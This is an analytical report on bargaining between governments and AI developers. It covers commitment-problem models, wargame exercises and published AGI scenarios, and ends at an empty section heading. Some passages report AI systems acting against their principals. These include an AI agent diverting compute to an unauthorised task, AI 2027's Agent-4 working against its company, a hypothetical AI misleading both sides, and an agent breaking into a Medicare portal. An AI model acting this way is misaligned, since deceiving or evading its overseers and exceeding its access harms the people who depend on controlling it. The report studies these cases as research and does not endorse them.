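A takeover would waste resources that the state and the developer could otherwise divide, so both should usually prefer a deal. The developer could give the state as much as the state would expect to gain from a takeover, and the two could share what the takeover would have wasted. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why countries go to war when they could make a similar deal instead. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, discusses Fearon's three explanations: hidden information, issues that cannot be divided, and promises that one side cannot be trusted to keep.

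In a simple version of the model, one state makes an offer and the other accepts it, rejects it or fights. If each knows the other's strength, the first state offers just enough to avoid a war. If the first state is unsure how much that is, it has to weigh the better chance that a generous offer will be accepted against keeping less for itself, so its best offer usually carries some risk of war.

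An ultimatum to a developer could be a similar gamble. Pentagon officials may have expected Anthropic to give way. Each side can try to correct the other's mistakes, but has reason to exaggerate its resolve. Sharing real evidence can also be dangerous. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that a negotiator who reveals information often cannot be sure the other side won't exploit it. A developer that showed officials a secret capability to prove its value might give them a reason to take that capability.

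Hidden information explains long conflicts less well than short ones, because both sides learn about each other as they fight. By late 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had spent months explaining their positions in two courts but still had not settled.

Powell argues that two sides can settle even an indivisible issue with smaller losses than fighting would cause, much as two companies can choose binding arbitration over a lawsuit. The final say over an AI system may look like such an issue. An independent panel could decide disputed military uses in the same way, but only if both sides obeyed it. Powell therefore treats indivisible issues as cases of the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot credibly promise to keep it.

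### The commitment problem with numbers

In this illustration, a state and a developer bargain over an AI system worth 1 in each of two periods, without discounting. The state can accept the developer's offer or try to seize the system. An attempt succeeds with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second, and reduces the state's payoff by c in either period. The state gets all the remaining value if the attempt succeeds, and the developer keeps it if the attempt fails.

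In the second period, seizure would be worth p₂ − c to the state, so the developer offers exactly that and keeps the rest. (This assumes that p₂ is at least c; otherwise the state would lose by seizing.) In the first period, the developer can give up at most the whole value, which is 1, so the best deal it can credibly offer is worth 1 + p₂ − c to the state over both periods.

Seizing the system at once is worth 2p₁ − c, because success gives the state both periods' value. No deal satisfies the state if

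2p₁ − c > 1 + p₂ − c, or more simply 2p₁ > 1 + p₂.

The loss from seizing the system, c, cancels out because the state bears it whether it seizes now or waits. Seizing now imposes the loss directly. If the state waits, the developer can offer it c less in the second period, knowing that the state would lose that much by seizing the system then.

In this model, the state seizes the system if its chance of success is about to fall by more than its present chance of failure (p₁ − p₂ > 1 − p₁). If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.3, the state seizes the system, because its chance of success will fall by 0.5 and its present chance of failure is only 0.2. If p₂ is 0.7, the fall is only 0.1, so there is a deal. A state never seizes the system if its present chance of success is no better than even, or if that chance is steady or improving.

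Suppose c is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.3. Immediate seizure gives the state 1.5 and the developer 0.4 on average. Both would do better if the developer gave up all of the first period's value and 0.55 of the second's, leaving the state with 1.55 and the developer with 0.45. But by the second period the state could get only 0.2 by seizing the system, so the developer would have no reason to hand over 0.55. The state foresees this and rejects any promise of that later payment.

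Powell's more general condition, which does not depend on who makes the offers, requires the shift in power to be larger than the total cost of conflict to both sides. With p₁ at 0.8 and p₂ at 0.3, seizure is certain only if its total cost to the state and the developer is less than 0.3.

A developer could make its promise more credible by giving the state something the developer cannot take back, such as a copy of the weights. This would help less if the copy soon became outdated. Stronger commitments can also be dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents could make both threats and promises more credible, and that rivals might rush to make incompatible commitments that no human can reverse.

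### Is the state gaining or losing power?

The obsolescing bargain and the commitment problem can predict opposite behaviour. If the developer has built data centres that it cannot move, the state gains bargaining power and can wait. The developer then has reason to act early, by demanding guarantees or building elsewhere. If the developer is becoming richer and harder to replace, the state loses bargaining power and may want to act while it still can.

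Evidence from 2026 supports each possibility. Anthropic accepted conditions so it could sell Fable 5 again. But the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately, and the National Security Agency was reportedly willing to accept limits to keep Mythos. The government may be gaining power over what developers can sell while becoming more dependent on their best models.

Several facts would help show which change matters more. The state is probably gaining power if each new contract gives it broader rights and it can replace a supplier more quickly each year, while the developer probably is if contracts contain more exceptions and switching takes longer. It also matters whether public employees can run and improve a model without its makers. A seizure just before a model was due to become much more capable would be good evidence of a commitment problem, while demands that rose steadily after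 a building boom would fit Vernon's theory better.

### How rivals change the bargain

When one developer refuses the state's terms, the state can turn to another, as the Pentagon turned to OpenAI when Anthropic refused. Altman later called OpenAI's deal rushed. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, argues that the wording OpenAI disclosed matters less than the bargaining environment that produced it. If the Pentagon makes "any lawful use" the starting point, a company has to negotiate for every protection. Developers could resist this better if they all insisted on the same limits, but an agreement to do so might break antitrust law.

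A close competitor also makes seizure less attractive, because the state can buy a similar system. Seizing one laboratory may also frighten the others into hiding their work or investing less. In the worked example, a system is worth the same in the second period whether or not the state seizes it. If researchers left and a seized system lost half its second-period value, immediate seizure would be worth 1.2 before costs, less than the 1.3 from waiting. The state would then prefer a deal even if its chance of a successful seizure was about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

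A rival state makes control of the best system more valuable, but it also makes disruption more damaging. Suppose that taking over a laboratory would set back research just as China was catching up, so that the American government would lose 0.5 by seizing it now but only 0.1 by seizing it later. With the same chances of success, seizing now would bring the government 1.1, compared with 1.2 from a deal. The loss no longer cancels out because it differs between the two periods. If officials expected China to catch up later, the loss could instead be larger in the later period, which would encourage an early takeover.

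A rival state may also respond to a takeover. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* argues that export controls and political hostility already make research cooperation between the American and Chinese governments very unlikely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a world in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Such threats work only if each country can see what the others are building. A single national laboratory might be easier to defend than several private ones, but it would also be an obvious target.

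### What the models leave out

These models usually treat the state and the developer as if each were one person with one set of interests. Powell shows that conflict can arise because factions within a country cannot trust each other to share power, even when a united country would not have fought. The Pentagon might refuse a deal that the National Security Agency would accept, because the two agencies would gain different things from it. Officials may also have private interests. Hart and colleagues find that a corrupt politician may privatise too much, because he can get larger bribes from a future owner, while one who wants to reward political supporters with public jobs may privatise too little.

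The players' payoffs are also hard to know. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) emphasises how much business Anthropic put at risk by refusing the Pentagon, but leaves open whether commercial gains elsewhere will make up for any losses. The company would have been easier to pressure if it had valued only government revenue. But a developer can refuse on principle and still benefit commercially, so outsiders cannot easily infer its aims from what it gives up.

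The parties may not calculate as the theory assumes. Hart observes that fully rational companies could write detailed procedures for renegotiating when unforeseen problems arise, which would often make ownership unnecessary. Real companies hardly ever do this, and he has concluded that people are not fully rational. Hegseth's public accusations of arrogance suggest that anger may sometimes matter as much as bargaining power.

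Fearon and Powell wrote about countries, which have no court to enforce agreements between them, whereas an American developer can sign a contract that a judge will enforce. In the worked example, an enforceable promise to hand over 0.55 in the second period would prevent the seizure. The commitment problem returns only if the contract is too vague or the developer becomes powerful enough to defy the court. A government often has more trouble binding itself, since a later Congress can repeal a law. In this respect, the theory may apply better to a developer deciding whether to trust the state than to a state deciding whether to trust a developer.

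Finally, the models assume that whoever controls an AI system can make it do what they want. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) drops this assumption in a model of the whole economy. Companies give an AI agent control over computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task. The paper examines whether the government could make society better off by restricting AI investment, and finds that the economy can settle with either a high or a low level of capacity diverted to the unauthorised task.

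In the worked example, a system that disobeyed its operators would be worth less to both sides. If seizure made the system harder to supervise, perhaps because experienced staff had left, the state would lose even more by taking it. But if officials believed that the developer was already losing control, they might seize the system to shut it down. The value of using it in the second period would then hardly matter, so the developer could not prevent the takeover by offering a larger share.

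## What happens when people play these conflicts out in exercises?

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or other parties in an invented crisis. The players hear about a situation and choose what to do. A facilitator works out the results, sometimes with dice or fixed rules, and describes the new situation, and the players choose again. Afterwards they discuss what they did and why. Because people make the decisions, anger, misunderstandings and disagreements between officials can arise, all of which are hard to represent in formal models.

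Some evidence suggests that role-play helps people predict decisions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes research in which experts and novices alike were poor at forecasting a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups whose members took the opposing parts and argued it out came much closer to what the real parties had decided. Nobody can yet check an exercise about a government and a company with AGI against real decisions in this way.

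Exercises are better at showing what could happen than how likely it is. If a player finds a way to evade an inspection, officials learn that the move is possible and that they have no response to it. But a move that comes up in half the games may do so because the rules reward it, because the facilitator gives it generous odds of success, or because the players have all read the same books.

### How Intelligence Rising works

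Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form role-plays that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began in 2017. In 2019 they gave it a fixed structure with eight roles: the presidents and defence ministers of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent.

The players negotiate and then act, openly or in secret. Each organisation has a limited amount of AI "talent" to spend on a technology tree, a chart on which earlier inventions unlock later ones. Players roll one die for each unit of talent they put into a project, so a company with more researchers is more likely to succeed but can still fail. A score called "world chaos" tracks global instability, including the harm that new AI products do.

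Each of the four teams could take only two policy actions a turn, so a president might have to choose between regulating a company and preparing for an election. Players described these actions in their own words, and the facilitator decided the outcomes using each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. In 2020 the designers adapted the game for online play and set formal conditions for winning. In the games that followed, an American election came every two turns, which represented four years, and a die roll adjusted for recent events decided it. The most advanced technology was "radically transformative AI", with effects on the scale of farming or the steam engine. Any team that built it rolled again to find out whether it was safe.

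A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. The designers tried a much shorter version but found it did not work.

### Forty-three games and three memories

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to twelve players, though games at conferences had as many as 60. At least 39 of the games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Groups from AI companies played four.

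The evidence is mostly what three facilitators remembered. They had filled in a form after only 17 of the games. A fourth author, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator their own forms to reread. Each then listed recurring patterns alone before they sorted the lists together. Working alone first made it harder for one facilitator to sway the others, but they had already been sharing lessons for years. They had also designed the game. They seldom give a number when they write that something happened "often" or "rarely".

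### How states and companies treated each other

Companies usually sided with their home state. The players for China and Tencent spent most of their turns at the same table planning together, although nobody had told them to. American companies also tended to join a bloc with the US government, but they deceived it much more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, but continues in secret.

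The US government often had to offer companies incentives, such as favourable regulation, to get their cooperation. Autonomous weapons were a common source of tension. In quite a few games, American companies agreed to develop them in return for resources or friendlier policy, and sometimes developed them secretly. In others, the company refused, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Late in the game, China often nationalised its company, while the United States was more likely to form a public-private partnership with a company or buy a stake in one. In one case it took a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. The companies in these partnerships often kept the final say over deploying the most advanced AI, even though the state supplied armed protection.

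American partnerships very rarely involved the Defense Production Act (DPA). Gruetzemacher and colleagues think companies escaped it because they were so rich and influential by the later turns of the game.

Company players talked a lot about safety, often to persuade governments to share the cost. But no team that could deploy radically transformative AI ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. This is more striking because many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI. However, the game had conditions for winning, and players who gambled on safety risked nothing real. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model suggests that a real company may sometimes be more cautious, although delaying a training run is easier than holding back a finished system while a rival catches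 up.

Players of one online game described how such a betrayal came about. After six years of game time, the United States and China agreed to stop most research on more capable AI and to police their own companies. China then gained a threatening lead in cyber power, so the American players privately let Alphabet develop a cyber weapon in breach of the agreement. Alphabet used the opportunity to pursue AGI. China attacked the company's headquarters, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China ended up in control.

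Alphabet's behaviour is believable, because a government that asks a company to help it break a treaty is badly placed to supervise the company afterwards. The war is weaker evidence, because it began partly through a mistake about the rules. Alphabet's player wanted to do the research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, and so did it in the open. One of the American players also admitted wavering between behaving as a real administration would and pursuing a personal hope for cooperation. The player for China had counted on facing kind people who cared about AI safety, and had planned to exploit that.

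### RAND's simulated crisis meetings

The American research organisation RAND runs a shorter exercise called "Day After AGI", in which all the players represent the government. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In many runs they play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They recommend a response to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then face a second stage, which is usually worse. RAND writes both stages beforehand, so the players' first recommendation does not affect what happens next.

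Girven, who works on the series, says RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year by October 2025. He counts more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 700 seats at two hours each. The website *RAND's "Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction, though readers sometimes claim more for exercises like these.

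### When a company asks for help

RAND's *Two Moonshots* scenario deals most directly with relations between a state and a developer. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. The players first learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company crosses a performance threshold, claims to have reached AGI, and asks for direct government support.

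The players had to judge whether the company's claims were right, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. They also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted a framework that would allow closer collaboration with developers as the technology became more powerful.

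Players disagreed about how far to go. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about safety would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A developer that asked such officials for help might regret it, because those procedures, though slow, protect companies from the government.

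Predd and colleagues do not mention taking over the company in their key takeaways. This is weak evidence that officials would not do so, because the company in the script wanted the government involved. No player had to negotiate on the company's behalf, so it could not reject the conditions on classified data, demand a price or threaten to sue. The exercise better shows what officials might offer a willing company than how they would treat one that refused.

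### What officials wanted from companies

In RAND's *Robot Insurgency* scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that have begun taking over factories. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with 50 players in total.

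The players found that they could do little without private companies. They wanted to analyse the rogue agents quickly, but most of the people who could do it worked in AI laboratories. Some players suggested a standing partnership with the laboratories, while others proposed a government team. They would have to learn what the agents were doing from the owners of the networks the agents had entered. Players also wanted manufacturers to help shut down dangerous machines, though some manufacturers were abroad.

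The players did not settle how the government would get this help. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines in advance. In two of the runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights, since anyone who gained control of them could turn off a large part of the economy. They were also unsure how to coordinate so many companies at short notice. The script treated every company as available to help, and nobody played a chief executive who wanted a court order before cooperating.

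*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players were divided over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress.

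That disagreement matters a great deal to developers because restricting models would take products away from them, as the export order of June 2026 did to Anthropic. Going after particular groups would leave the products on sale, but officials would probably want the companies to watch their users and report suspicious ones. Developers might prefer that surveillance to losing products, though their customers might not.

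RAND has also used games, along with interviews and published research, to consider what companies should do voluntarily. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* concludes that the firms developing and deploying AI should manage its technical and operational risks because they are closest to those risks. This fits what the players in *Robot Insurgency* found, but it does not settle who decides if a company judges a risk acceptable and the government disagrees.

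### Giving the AI systems a player

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, runs an exercise in which people play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. Its staff ran about 25 of these while preparing the scenario. Like the scenario, the exercise assumes that AI will soon do much of the work of AI research.

Adding a player for the AI could considerably change a dispute between a state and a developer. An AI with aims of its own might tell each side what that side wants to hear, or give officials a reason to distrust the company. A president who seized a laboratory could find that its AI did not obey the government either. But a human player has to guess what such an AI would want, and may base that guess more on fiction than on anything researchers have observed.

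The exercise is known mainly for its contribution to *AI 2027*, a single story that cannot show how often players acting as president took over a company or how often the company gave way. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are therefore much more useful for identifying patterns, even though the record of those games has weaknesses.

### How the design shapes the result

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator can decide how hard a takeover will be. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, it had to pass extra checks. One represented opposition in Congress, and another represented a legal challenge by setting the government's soft power against the company's. These checks are reasonable, but with them in place it is unsurprising that full nationalisation was rarer in the United States than in China. A facilitator who expected a frightened Congress to act quickly could have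 made the checks easier to pass, and the same players might have produced a different pattern.

The designers also set up the exercise so that companies would race ahead and create new problems unless governments acted early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments were slow and mostly reacted to events. The players did choose to react late, but the rules gave them only two actions a turn and a steady stream of emergencies to handle. Real officials are busy too, so this may be a good assumption, but it means the result isn't independent evidence that governments are slow.

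Few players know AI companies from the inside. Avin and colleagues noticed that many had some idea of what an American president cares about, but not of what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory cares about. A player who has never had to raise money or keep researchers from leaving may make the company bolder or more obedient than it would be. In the four *Robot Insurgency* runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Their views show how people who might advise a president think about companies, but could not show how a company would respond.

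In Intelligence Rising, a die roll stands in for the voters. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Some of that sensitivity may come from players' ideas about the other party, since his study found that even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one. RAND's players face no election, and they discussed the public's reaction in only two of the *Robot Insurgency* runs.

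Courts are even less visible. In Intelligence Rising, a single dice roll represents everything a judge might do to a takeover. In 2026, by contrast, two courts considered the same dispute and reached opposite conclusions about the government's motives. A two-hour crisis meeting leaves no time for a lawsuit. Exercises like these probably make governments look more decisive than they are when someone sues.

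### When exercises agree

Players in both Intelligence Rising and RAND's exercises found that governments understood too little about the most advanced AI and needed the companies' help. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had reached it from different starting points. Both sets of designers assumed that private companies lead the technology, and both drew many players from the fairly small world of AI policy. Most players of Intelligence Rising were young, educated and from Europe or North America.

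Running the same exercise many times does not remove these problems. If a scenario begins with a company asking for help, even a hundred runs will not show what happens when a company refuses. A result is more credible if it holds when the design changes, for example when different facilitators set the odds or people from AI companies play the companies. RAND plans something similar for *Robot Insurgency*, with new runs in which players might have better tools for tracing the attack.

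Results that go against the players' own wishes are also more informative. Safety-minded players never held back a finished system, and that is worth taking seriously even though the rules rewarded finishing first. The finding would be more convincing if another group got the same result in a game without that reward.

### The Defense Production Act in the games and in 2026

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the DPA as a way for federal agencies to nationalise a company or take control of its operations, but the real Act has no clear power to do either. Their finding that governments rarely invoke it in the games may therefore indicate how rare takeovers are, but not how often governments would use milder measures such as priority orders and reporting duties. For the same reason, events in 2026 support the finding less than they first appear to. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with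 the Act in February and then used a different law.

The games also don't show how often players threatened to use the Act. A president whose threats work doesn't need to invoke it, so "very rarely" could mean that nobody thought of the Act or that presidents won every argument by threatening to use it. In 2026 the threat came in a dispute over contract terms, long before anyone claimed to have AGI. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, which explains its restraint at least as well as Anthropic's wealth and influence do.

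Even if no player had used the DPA in any of the 43 games, that would be only weak evidence about how likely its use is. If the games had been independent, the true rate in such games could still be as high as about 7 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard. They were not independent, so the uncertainty is larger, and nobody knows how closely the rate in games matches the rate at which the US government would use the Act.

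In 2026, the US government excluded an American developer from military supply chains and barred foreigners from using that developer's newest models. Neither measure is among the recurring patterns that the three facilitators identified in the exercises, although players could write almost any policy in their own words. Most players were in a race against China, where a president has strong reasons to recruit American companies and little reason to punish one.

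## What do written scenarios assume about the two sides?

A scenario tells one detailed story about the future, whereas a forecast gives a probability that others can later score. In a role-play, different people play the two sides, but the writer of a scenario decides both what the government demands and how the company answers, so neither side can do anything the writer has not thought of. Scenarios are therefore weak evidence of what will happen, but good evidence of what their writers assume about governments and companies.

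Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing, but also less likely to happen as written. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance. A scenario that is wrong overall may still be right about most of its steps, so it makes sense to test the steps separately.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

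Leopold Aschenbrenner published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter on the state, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone likes it. He calls this his main claim and says it is descriptive (Aschenbrenner, 2024).

In Aschenbrenner's account, scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that superintelligence is close. Then something alarms them, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, an AI helping novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI. He compares this to early 2020, when many officials dismissed COVID-19, but within weeks Congress was spending trillions of dollars.

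The project he describes is less like nationalisation than its reputation suggests. The developers might form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, and work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. They would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would pay for the chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed. He says very little about what would happen if a company refused to join.

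### OpenBrain and the White House

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, invent an American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. Its relations with the government develop as follows:

- *Late 2026.* The Pentagon buys more AI services from OpenBrain, though its purchasing rules slow it down.
- *February 2027.* OpenBrain shows officials a new model, Agent-2, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company. Someone suggests nationalisation. The president's advisers from the technology industry warn him against it, and he adds security requirements to the Pentagon contract instead. China then steals the model's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.
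- *May 2027.* The contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. Some foreigners lose their roles, as do employees who sympathise with AI safety and might leak information.
- *August 2027.* The government wiretaps employees to catch spies. It also plans to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), if necessary, to take the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain.
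- *October 2027.* A leaked memo reveals evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest.

The committee must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the company keeps using it, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and the company shuts Agent-4 down after finding more evidence against it. The president uses the DPA to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. Those companies' leaders support the plan because they get a place in the new project. The committee grows to include five to ten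 executives and five to ten officials, among them the president, and this small group gains enormous power.

### A company at war with its own government

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of nearly all humans according to who, if anyone, intends to kill. They present their stories as possibilities that people can avoid, not as predictions.

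In one story, robotics companies fight their own governments. By 2029 the companies' robots can mine and manufacture everything needed to build more robots. Political parties take opposite sides, and most legislatures fail to agree on any rules. Authoritarian states take over their robotics industries. Companies elsewhere ask for permission to use their robots for national defense and get no answer. Employees who still trust the government resign, so those who remain are increasingly hostile to it.

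A foreign state then sends spy drones to a company's site. The company destroys them and attacks drone bases in the foreign country without permission. When its own government sends police, the executives fear for their lives and freedom, and order a secret cyberattack on that government to distract it. The government traces the attack and sends in the military. Robotics companies elsewhere see this as a terrifying precedent, and many begin fighting their own governments. One releases a deadly pathogen, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine, and most people die.

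The story assumes that AI companies no longer depend on anyone else. Today's developers rent computers and depend on public electricity grids and chips made mostly in Taiwan, so a company whose executive ordered such an attack could lose its electricity within hours.

### A path by stages

A 2026 article in the Cairo Review forecasts that the US government's control over AI will grow in stages. The government first learns more about AI models through reporting, testing and security rules. It then gains a say over some training runs and releases. In the third stage, developers do classified work, keep selected models in secure facilities and give the government priority in a crisis. Hard nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

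The article lists four possible triggers for moving to the third stage or beyond: a model with a dangerous new capability, a major advance that regulators discover too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

| | Aschenbrenner | *AI 2027* | Critch and Tsimerman | The Cairo Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers state action | Expert agreement and a frightening demonstration | Hacking ability, the theft of a model, then a leaked memo | A company's unauthorised attack abroad | A dangerous capability, a missed advance, military dependence or a foreign shock |
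| Who holds the weights | A joint venture at a secure site | OpenBrain, with government help on security | The companies | The companies, with secure facilities for selected models |
| Who decides on release | The government at first | OpenBrain, until a joint committee gains authority over it | The companies, because legislatures are deadlocked | The companies, with a growing government say |
| Whether the company cooperates | Yes, more or less voluntarily | Yes; rivals also join in the slowdown ending | No | Mostly, because it needs power, permits and contracts |
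| What the rival state does | Steals secrets and probably starts its own project | Merges its developers, steals a model and races; in the slowdown ending it also seeks a deal and considers war | Sends spy drones | May achieve a breakthrough that alarms Washington |
| Whether AI influences the decision | No | Yes, as an adviser to the company and, in the slowdown ending, to the president | No | No |

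### Do states notice in time?

Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late and clumsily but with great force. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 was abrupt, but officials acted only three days after the launch and used modest force by his standards. Congress has also told the Pentagon to look further ahead. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarises a law that requires the department to set up a committee by April 2026 to assess where AI is heading, and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

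Officials know much less about what models do inside companies, which is where the main danger arises in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the White House learns about new models mostly because OpenBrain chooses to brief it. Real governments are in a similar position. Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal only when the company emailed almost 12 weeks later.

The American government has interfered with a release sooner than Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined. In their story, OpenBrain releases a model in July 2027, a week after giving it to outside testers, who find that it could help amateurs design a biological weapon. Nobody stops the launch, partly because the model is extremely hard to jailbreak. In reality, the Commerce Department effectively took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 over a jailbreak that many security experts considered minor. The fictional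 safeguards are stronger than any yet built, and a government that trusts a developer's safeguards has less reason to block a release.

### Does national security outweigh commerce?

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared the essay's forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true or were on track, including the shortage of electricity for data centres. The political forecasts had done much worse. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed an AI coalition.

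Export policy moved in the opposite direction to what Aschenbrenner expected. He had asked whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, expecting the answer to be no. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorised 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips for two Gulf companies. The next month Trump announced that Nvidia could sell powerful chips to China if the US government got 25 per cent of the revenue.

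Dubach concludes that stories with dates work better for steady trends, such as growth in compute, than for politics, which depends on elections and coalitions. This seems right, but his comparison stops three weeks before the order against Fable 5. That order put security ahead of commerce by cutting off every foreign customer from two American products. But it lasted only 18 days, and the administration did not give up its chip sales. Officials seem willing to sacrifice commerce when a particular danger alarms them, but not as a general policy.

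The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits neither priority well. In the scenarios, a government worried about security wants the best model as soon as possible, but the Pentagon gave up much of its access to a leading model because the supplier would not accept a contract term. None of the scenarios gives much weight to the Pentagon's strongest argument, that the state should not have to ask a company's permission.

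### Will executives accept control in return for protection?

Aschenbrenner thinks developers need the state's protection from spies, and the rival executives in *AI 2027* accept soft nationalisation in exchange for a share of power. In 2026, developers accepted some control, but mostly for other reasons. The government mainly offered Anthropic and OpenAI freedom from its own restrictions. Anthropic made its commitments of 30 June to get export controls lifted, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 while those controls were still in force.

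Executives have also asked for more government control than the government wanted, as Amodei did when he proposed giving it the power to block dangerous models. But he wanted a law with fair procedures that applied to every developer, and his company sued when the Pentagon punished it alone. A scenario that treats a company's cooperation as a yes-or-no question leaves out the possibility that the company would accept control under such a law but resist being singled out.

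Critch and Tsimerman assume that government pressure would bring rival companies together. But in reality, OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Some OpenAI and Google employees did support Anthropic, but they did it by filing a court brief, and courts play no part in the story.

### Does one company lead?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead means the government cannot replace the company without losing time to China, so the government adds conditions and gives the company more resources. Aschenbrenner expected two or three leading developers but thought the state would merge them, which would also have created a single leader.

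By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers, which made it much easier to punish Anthropic. This may be the best explanation of why the real dispute looked so different from the fictional ones. The exception was the National Security Agency, which could not easily switch to a rival model and was reportedly willing to accept some limits. Both its position and its behavior were closer to those of the White House in the story.

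The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since dropped this assumption in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The new scenario notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only one month behind. A commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that the scenario also assumes that Agent-4 resists the company and that the US government acts competently. The second assumption is generous, given the government's hurried handling of Fable 5.

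### What else the authors have changed

Kokotajlo and colleagues have also revised their dates. In July 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* saying that changes to their forecast had made their median date for a "superhuman coder" a year and a half later. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading developer's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In a November note, they explained that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median dates were somewhat later. In December they replaced a graph because they had made a mistake in producing the original curve.

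Slower AI development would change relations between the state and the companies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about nine months, and Congress has time to do little more than issue subpoenas. With several more years, Congress could pass laws and courts could review the president's actions.

The team's more recent work is about what governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Larsen and his co-authors want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries developing AI gradually. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which such a deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Recommending this deal does not mean the authors now expect governments to cooperate.

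### Correct predictions and mere resemblances

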